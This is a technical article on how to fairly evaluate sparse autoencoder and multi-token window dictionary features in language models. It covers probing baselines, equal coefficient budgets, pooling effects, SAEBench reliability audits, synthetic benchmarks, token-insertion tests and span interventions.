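In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that probes on SAE features slightly outperformed probes on raw activations on a single dataset. They took the maximum of each feature over all tokens of a text, and for the baseline they did the same with each dimension of the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that this baseline was too weak.

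Taking the maximum over tokens gives an SAE feature's strongest occurrence in the text, but the maximum of a single coordinate of a raw activation rarely means anything, because models usually encode a concept along a direction that mixes many coordinates. Suppose a concept lies along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and two tokens have the activations $(3, -3)$ and $(-3, 3)$. Neither activation has any component along that direction. But taking the maximum of each coordinate gives $(3, 3)$, which has a component of about 4.2, so the pooling creates evidence for a concept that neither token contains.

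Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained a probe that learns which tokens to read:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot x_t)}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot x_u)}$$

The vector $q$ sets how much each position counts, and $v$ scores its activation. They compared this probe with SAE probes that use 128 features, on 60 datasets picked at random from their 113:

| SAE probe | Baseline on raw activations | Datasets where the SAE probe wins |
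|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention-pooled, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

Pooling seemed to make SAE features far more competitive, but more than half of the improvement disappeared once the baseline could also read several tokens. These percentages come from small counts. They match 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46 but don't correspond to whole numbers out of 60, so the comparison may have left out some datasets, such as ties.

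The attention-pooled probe helps on some tasks but not others. It raised the AUC from 0.780 to 0.872 on the task about places in Manhattan, but on an arithmetic task the AUC went from 0.979 to 0.977. The researchers also tried a cruder way to read the whole text, reducing each token's activation to 20 numbers and joining the results end to end. With this method, the AUC on a physics task fell from 0.885 to 0.541. A text of 1,024 tokens gives such a probe 20,480 inputs, with at most 1,024 training examples to fit them.

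This baseline also has a limit that matters for joint-only information. The probe answers "yes" when $s$ exceeds some threshold $c$, and

$$s - c = \frac{\sum_t \exp(q \cdot x_t)\,(v \cdot x_t - c)}{\sum_t \exp(q \cdot x_t)}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the answer depends on a sum with one term per position. If one position encodes only $a$ and the other only $b$, the sum cannot separate the cases where exactly one bit is 1 from the rest, for the same reason that a linear probe fails. The attention-pooled probe can search and average, but a task that tests for joint-only information also needs a baseline that multiplies values from different positions.

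In their main experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a practitioner would gain anything from having SAE probes available. For each dataset, they chose the probe with the best validation AUC from five kinds trained on raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. They then repeated the choice with SAE probes added to the options. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no average advantage with few training examples or unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes didn't help when some training labels were wrong, and they often generalised worse to a different kind of text.

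In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the paper's two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, say they were misled several times by promising results that vanished against a stronger baseline. For example, SAE probes seemed to win on some noisy datasets when Subhash and Josh picked the best method using test data, but not when they used validation data. SAE features also revealed that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI-written text ended with a full stop more often, but a logistic regression probe run over ordinary text revealed the same flaw.

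They still consider interpretation the best case for current SAEs. Existing tools made such findings much easier to reach with SAEs, and logistic regression might miss a flaw that is only the second or third strongest cue.

One commenter on the post replied that the results matter little to anyone who wants SAEs only to discover unknown features, but still counted them as evidence against wider usefulness. Another argued that even a perfect SAE could lose to a probe on raw activations, because a label might combine more basic features than a $k$-sparse probe can use, while a probe on raw activations can add up any number of weakly related directions. The experiments also used the same layer for every task, and the model may represent some labels better at another layer.

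The reply about discovery is reasonable, since a supervised probe needs labels in advance. But researchers would have to test it differently, by showing that the features help people find something they would otherwise have missed and then confirming the finding on new texts. A window dictionary could be useful in this way even if a probe on raw activations beat it on every known label. When the goal is discovery, the raw-activation probe is a ceiling, and the main comparison is with other dictionaries.

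Random features are another useful baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that Korznikov and colleagues found that random-feature baselines matched trained SAEs on sparse probing, automated interpretation and causal editing. A window method should also beat an untrained version of itself that reads the same positions.

### Counting active features over a window

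Suppose a per-token SAE has 20 active features at each position, and a window dictionary has 20 for each five-token window. Both have an $L_0$ of 20, counted per token for the SAE and per window for the window dictionary. But the SAE uses 100 coefficients to describe the same window, so the window dictionary has a fifth of the budget.

The window dictionary can partly make up for this if features persist. Suppose 12 of the 20 per-token features stay active at constant strength over all five tokens, and the other eight are different at each one. The window then contains

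$$12 + 5 \times 8 = 52$$

distinct features, and a window dictionary can represent them with 52 coefficients instead of 100. With only 20, it has to leave something out. If it keeps the persistent features and drops the others, it may do well on a topic task and badly on parts of speech, even though it has found nothing that the SAE missed.

Unequal budgets can affect probing scores directly. Among SAEs that encode a single position, Kantamneni and colleagues found that those with a larger $L_0$ gave better probes, while dictionary size made relatively little difference. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that a single extra coefficient can also affect reconstruction. The paper proposes a "bypass", which removes the activation's most variable direction before the SAE encodes it and adds it back afterwards. This gave the new SAE 65 coefficients instead of the standard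 64. When the budget was reduced to 64, the new SAE kept only 68–80% of its improvement in reconstruction on three of the four models tested, but almost all of it on Qwen-2.5-7B.

A fair test therefore needs at least two comparisons, since a single setting is unlikely to match the dictionaries on both coefficients per window and reconstruction error. One comparison gives each dictionary the same number of coefficients per window, here 100. The other trains each dictionary at several levels of sparsity and compares versions with the same reconstruction error. The probe also needs a fixed budget. A probe limited to five pooled SAE features receives five numbers, but each number summarises values from all five positions, so this probe isn't equivalent to one that receives five feature values from particular positions.

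Equal numbers of coefficients don't make the codes exactly equal either. Choosing 20 active features from a dictionary of 16,384 takes about 219 bits, so a per-token SAE uses about 1,095 bits to specify its active features at five positions. Choosing 100 from a window dictionary of the same size takes only about 875. (The window dictionary instead stores the arrangement over positions in its weights.)

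Reconstruction error needs care too, because one direction can dominate it. In the middle layers studied by *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a single direction often accounts for most of the variance, because the activations at some tokens contain a few enormous values. If its share is $w$ and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of everything else}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w}$$

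With $w = 0.97$, the ratio is about 33. On Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Two dictionaries can therefore have nearly identical total errors but very different errors outside that direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first position of each text lowers the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. Researchers therefore also have to decide whether windows may include that position, and apply the same rule to every method.

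Parameter counts show another cost of reading several positions. An SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma-2-2B has an encoder and a decoder with 2,304 weights per feature each:

$$2 \times 2{,}304 \times 16{,}384 \approx 75 \text{ million}$$

A temporal crosscoder over five tokens has separate weights for each position, about 377 million in total. Matching the SAE's parameter count would limit it to about 3,277 features. If its windows don't overlap, five activations provide only one training example for the crosscoder but five for the SAE. Matching everything at once is impossible, so papers should report parameters, training tokens and training steps, and include at least one SAE with a larger dictionary.

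### Mean pooling, last tokens and changed rankings

The way researchers pool features can change which dictionary scores higher. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares its bypass SAEs with standard ones on four tasks, which cover film reviews, news topics, product reviews and emotions. Each probe uses 20 features, taking either each feature's mean over up to 64 tokens or its value at the final token. The table shows the bypass SAE's accuracy minus the standard SAE's, in percentage points, averaged over the four tasks and five training runs.

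| Model | Mean over tokens | Last token | Same winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.31 | +0.26 | No |
| Pythia-160M | +0.50 | +5.86 | Yes |
| Pythia-1.4B | +0.95 | −0.27 | No |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.32 | +0.56 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.17 | −0.52 | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.38 | +2.18 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.26 | −0.49 | No |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.26 | −0.29 | No |

The winner changes in four of the eight models, but all the differences are below one point. For three of those four, the 95% interval for the mean-pooled difference includes zero, so these three reversals could easily be noise. The change is larger for Pythia-160M, where an advantage of half a point grows to almost six points when the probe reads only the last token. The inputs also differ in length, since the last-token probes use texts of up to 128 tokens, so pooling may not account for the whole change.

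Switching from the mean to the last token also lowers accuracy by 8–18 points for the standard SAEs, much more than the usual difference between the two designs. If researchers averaged one method's features across tokens and used only the last token's features for the other, the choice of pooling would almost certainly determine which method scored higher.

As in the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, a simple probe on raw activations did better than either dictionary. A probe on the mean activation scored between 79% and 86%, and in all eight models it beat the mean-pooled SAE probes, even those with 100 features.

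Each kind of pooling can also pick up its own artefacts. A last-token probe can rely on how texts end. In the dataset of human and AI-written text, one SAE feature reached an AUC of 0.82 while firing mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Under max pooling, a feature's value tends to rise with the length of the text. The safest procedure is to give every dictionary and the raw activations the same pooling options, choose among them on validation data, and report the results for each option.

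### Three tests of the benchmarks themselves

Even a well-matched comparison is uninformative if the benchmark score changes too much between runs. Chanin audited six of the evaluations in SAEBench by rerunning each with different random seeds, checking whether the scores tracked the true quality of SAEs on artificial data, and testing whether the scores could distinguish SAEs during training.

For the first test, Chanin evaluated one SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times. Any difference between the scores is then noise from the evaluation. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, the smallest difference between two single scores that is reliable at the 95% level is

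$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs. Some of the results were:

| Evaluation | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
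| Original sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The sae-probes evaluation is a later addition to SAEBench, based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. With one feature per probe, it can detect differences almost nine times smaller than the original sparse probing test can.

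Chanin recommends against using two of the evaluations. *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. It deletes the features most associated with the unwanted property and measures how much of the bias disappears. *Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) deletes the features whose removal most damages the probe for one class, such as a profession, and measures how much more that probe degrades than the probes for other classes.

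In the test on artificial data, Chanin scored 35 SAEs of five designs, along with an "oracle" that had the correct features and strengths. At the standard setting, the oracle's SCR score was lower than those of 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test deleted 500 features, better SAEs tended to get lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between SCR and how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. For TPP at its standard setting, the correlation was about zero. For sparse probing, it was 0.82 when each probe used 16 features and the labels combined several true features. On labels for single features, though, almost every SAE scored above 99%, so the test couldn't distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones.

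Chanin tested whether the evaluations could distinguish between SAEs by applying them to copies saved at many points during training. When the tests deleted 500 features, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, which would suggest that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. A harder comparison used four Matryoshka variants that differed only in their number of nested levels, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 measures showed a difference between variants that Chanin could confidently distinguish from chance. Four of these measured reconstruction. The others were sae-probes with one or five features and one score from RAVEL, an evaluation that changes one fact about an entity and checks whether its other facts stay the same.

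The differences between variants were small even for sae-probes, and with 16 features, the best variant was different in each of the three training runs. With only one training run per variant, the apparent winner would have depended mostly on the random seed.

The audit used Gemma-2-2B for this part, and all of its SAEs encode one position at a time, so the thresholds in the table don't carry over to window methods. Researchers would have to measure the noise again for their own task and include the variation between training runs, which reseeding the evaluation leaves out. For example, if scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the true difference between two methods is also 0.01, it takes about 16 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 95% confidence level. Few groups can train a large window dictionary that many times.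 With three runs of each method, only differences several times the standard deviation are worth interpreting.

### Whether SynthSAEBench has a sequence axis

The artificial data in the audit come from a benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, designed to resemble language model activations while keeping the true features known. The standard version has 16,384 feature directions in a space of 768 dimensions. To generate an activation, it first draws correlated random numbers $g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$, and feature $i$ fires if $g_i$ exceeds a threshold that gives the feature its intended frequency. It then draws a strength $c_i$ for each active feature and adds everything up:

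$$x = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

Many of the features form trees, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if a more general one such as "dog" is. Sibling features can't be active together.

SynthSAEBench includes correlations between features within one activation, but each activation is an independent draw with no position in a sequence. A window of five draws would have no cross-token structure, so a window method would have no multi-token features to find. A good score on the benchmark is therefore evidence only about how well a method encodes single activations.

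A simple change would add persistence. Instead of drawing $g$ afresh at each position, the generator could keep part of its previous value:

$$g_t = \rho\, g_{t-1} + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\;\varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

A larger $\rho$ would make features last longer without changing how often each one fires or the correlations within a position, apart from effects of the tree rules. Ordered patterns would need another rule, such as one feature usually firing right after another. To create joint-only information, the generator could make a third feature depend on whether exactly one of two earlier features had fired.

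Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an encoder has learned the true features, which matters for comparisons at equal reconstruction. In the existing benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite reconstructing activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their active features one after another, reconstructed activations better by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the true features. A flexible window encoder might do the same with overlaps between positions.

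### Features that respond to a few inserted tokens

A feature can reliably predict a label on a large dataset and still detect something much simpler than what the label describes. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this for SAE features that seem to represent reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. They compared each feature's maximum activation over 64-token passages of step-by-step reasoning with its maximum over passages of ordinary web text. In each experiment, they kept the 100 features with the largest standardised difference.

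Next, they found the tokens that each feature was most active on and inserted a few of them into the ordinary text. If the feature represented reasoning, three words such as "wait" or "but" shouldn't activate it. They also inserted pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them.

Between 45% and 90% of the features responded to inserted tokens, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A feature counted as responding if its strongest effect, over all the ways of inserting tokens, was at least 0.2 standard deviations. In the paper's three main models, 23–66% of features met a stricter threshold of 0.8 standard deviations. So token cues explain many of these features, but some of those counted at the lower threshold respond only slightly.

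Ma and colleagues then examined 248 features that had not responded. A language model proposed what each feature detects, wrote non-reasoning texts that should activate it, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that they should not. None of the 248 passed. The test is strict because the language model had up to ten attempts to find counterexamples. Running it on features whose meaning is already well established would show how often a good feature fails. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many features.

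A simplified calculation in the paper suggests why SAEs might favour such cues. Suppose reasoning texts share a cue of strength 1 along one direction, and the reasoning itself contributes a vector of typical length 1 spread over 100 other directions, so that its typical strength along each is 0.1. With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$, the best code sets strengths below 0.25 to zero and subtracts 0.25 from the others. The cue keeps a strength of 0.75, but by the paper's bound, at most about 1.4% of the reasoning vector's squared length survives.

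The insertion test must be interpreted differently for a candidate multi-token feature. A feature for "patrolling" should respond when `pat` and `rolling` appear next to each other in that order. To check that it depends on this pattern, researchers would also need to insert the two tokens separately, in reverse order, and some distance apart. If the feature responds just as strongly to `rolling` alone, it is a token feature, even if its encoder reads several positions.

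A feature can also be narrower than the label. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. When the same texts were translated into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature never fired on the French phrase.

### Interventions over a span

A feature that passes all these tests predicts the label, but the model may no longer use the information, as in the later layers of the spelling task. Researchers can test this by changing the feature inside the model and observing whether the output changes as predicted. A change in the output isn't enough to show what the feature represents. Ma and colleagues point out that strengthening a feature for the token "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often, even if the feature doesn't represent reflection or backtracking.

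One experiment in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* copies the values of five features, at every position, between two sentences that call for different verbs, such as "is" and "are". This should reverse the model's preference between the verbs. A useful control copies the values from a sentence where only a noun other than the subject has changed, which should leave the preference unchanged. The edit counts as a success only if both happen.

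On Gemma-2-2B this worked in 77% of cases. The same procedure worked in only 2.7% of cases for indirect objects, where the model has to work out, for example, that the next name after "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" is Mary. No model or feature-selection method exceeded 13% on this task. The task depends on a relation between several names, which five per-token features may be unable to capture, but the relevant computation might also happen at another layer.

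The choice of features also had a large effect. On Pythia-1.4B, features chosen from the 50 that seemed most important never succeeded in changing the verb. Many of them helped reconstruct the dominant direction. Excluding features aligned with that direction raised the success rate to 67%.

Adding a vector of length 10 at five positions is a larger change than adding it at one, so each of the five edits should have a length of $10/\sqrt{5} \approx 4.5$ to keep the total squared length the same. A window feature and a per-token feature should also be edited at the same positions and layer, with the effect measured at the same later token. Adding a random direction over the same span, with the same total squared length, shows how much an arbitrary disturbance of that size affects the output.

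When researchers edit a feature, everything else in the activations should stay the same. Replacing the activations with a dictionary's reconstruction also removes whatever the dictionary failed to capture, which may be more for a window dictionary. Adding only the change due to the feature to the original activations avoids this. The text should also stay fixed, at least at first, because if the model generates new tokens after each edit, later activations differ due to both the edit and the new words.

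Setting a feature to zero can create activations that the model never encounters. Researchers can use values from other texts instead, but the results depend on which values they choose. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranked features in GPT-2 by the damage done when random values replaced their own. Only 4% of the top 50 features had a match in another training run when values were replaced at every token, compared with 83% when non-zero values were substituted only where the feature was already active. To replace a feature's values across a span, researchers should copy a whole sequence of values from another text. Drawing each position's value separately would destroy the feature's persistence as well as its content, so a change in the output could come from either loss.

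To show that the model combines several positions, the researchers have to edit them separately as well as together. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the changes in the log odds of an answer after editing each position alone, and $E_{12}$ the change after editing both. The interaction is

$$E_{12} - E_1 - E_2$$

If each position adds its own evidence, the interaction is zero. If the answer depends on whether exactly one of two bits is 1, flipping either bit reverses the answer, but flipping both leaves it unchanged. If either single flip moves the log odds from 2 to −2, then $E_1 = E_2 = -4$ and $E_{12} = 0$, so the interaction is 8. The tag-swapping experiment of Feng and Steinhardt had this pattern.

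Saturation can also produce an interaction, for example if either edit alone already pushes the answer as far as it will go. Repeating the edits at several smaller strengths helps separate the two explanations, because saturation should fade as the edits get weaker.
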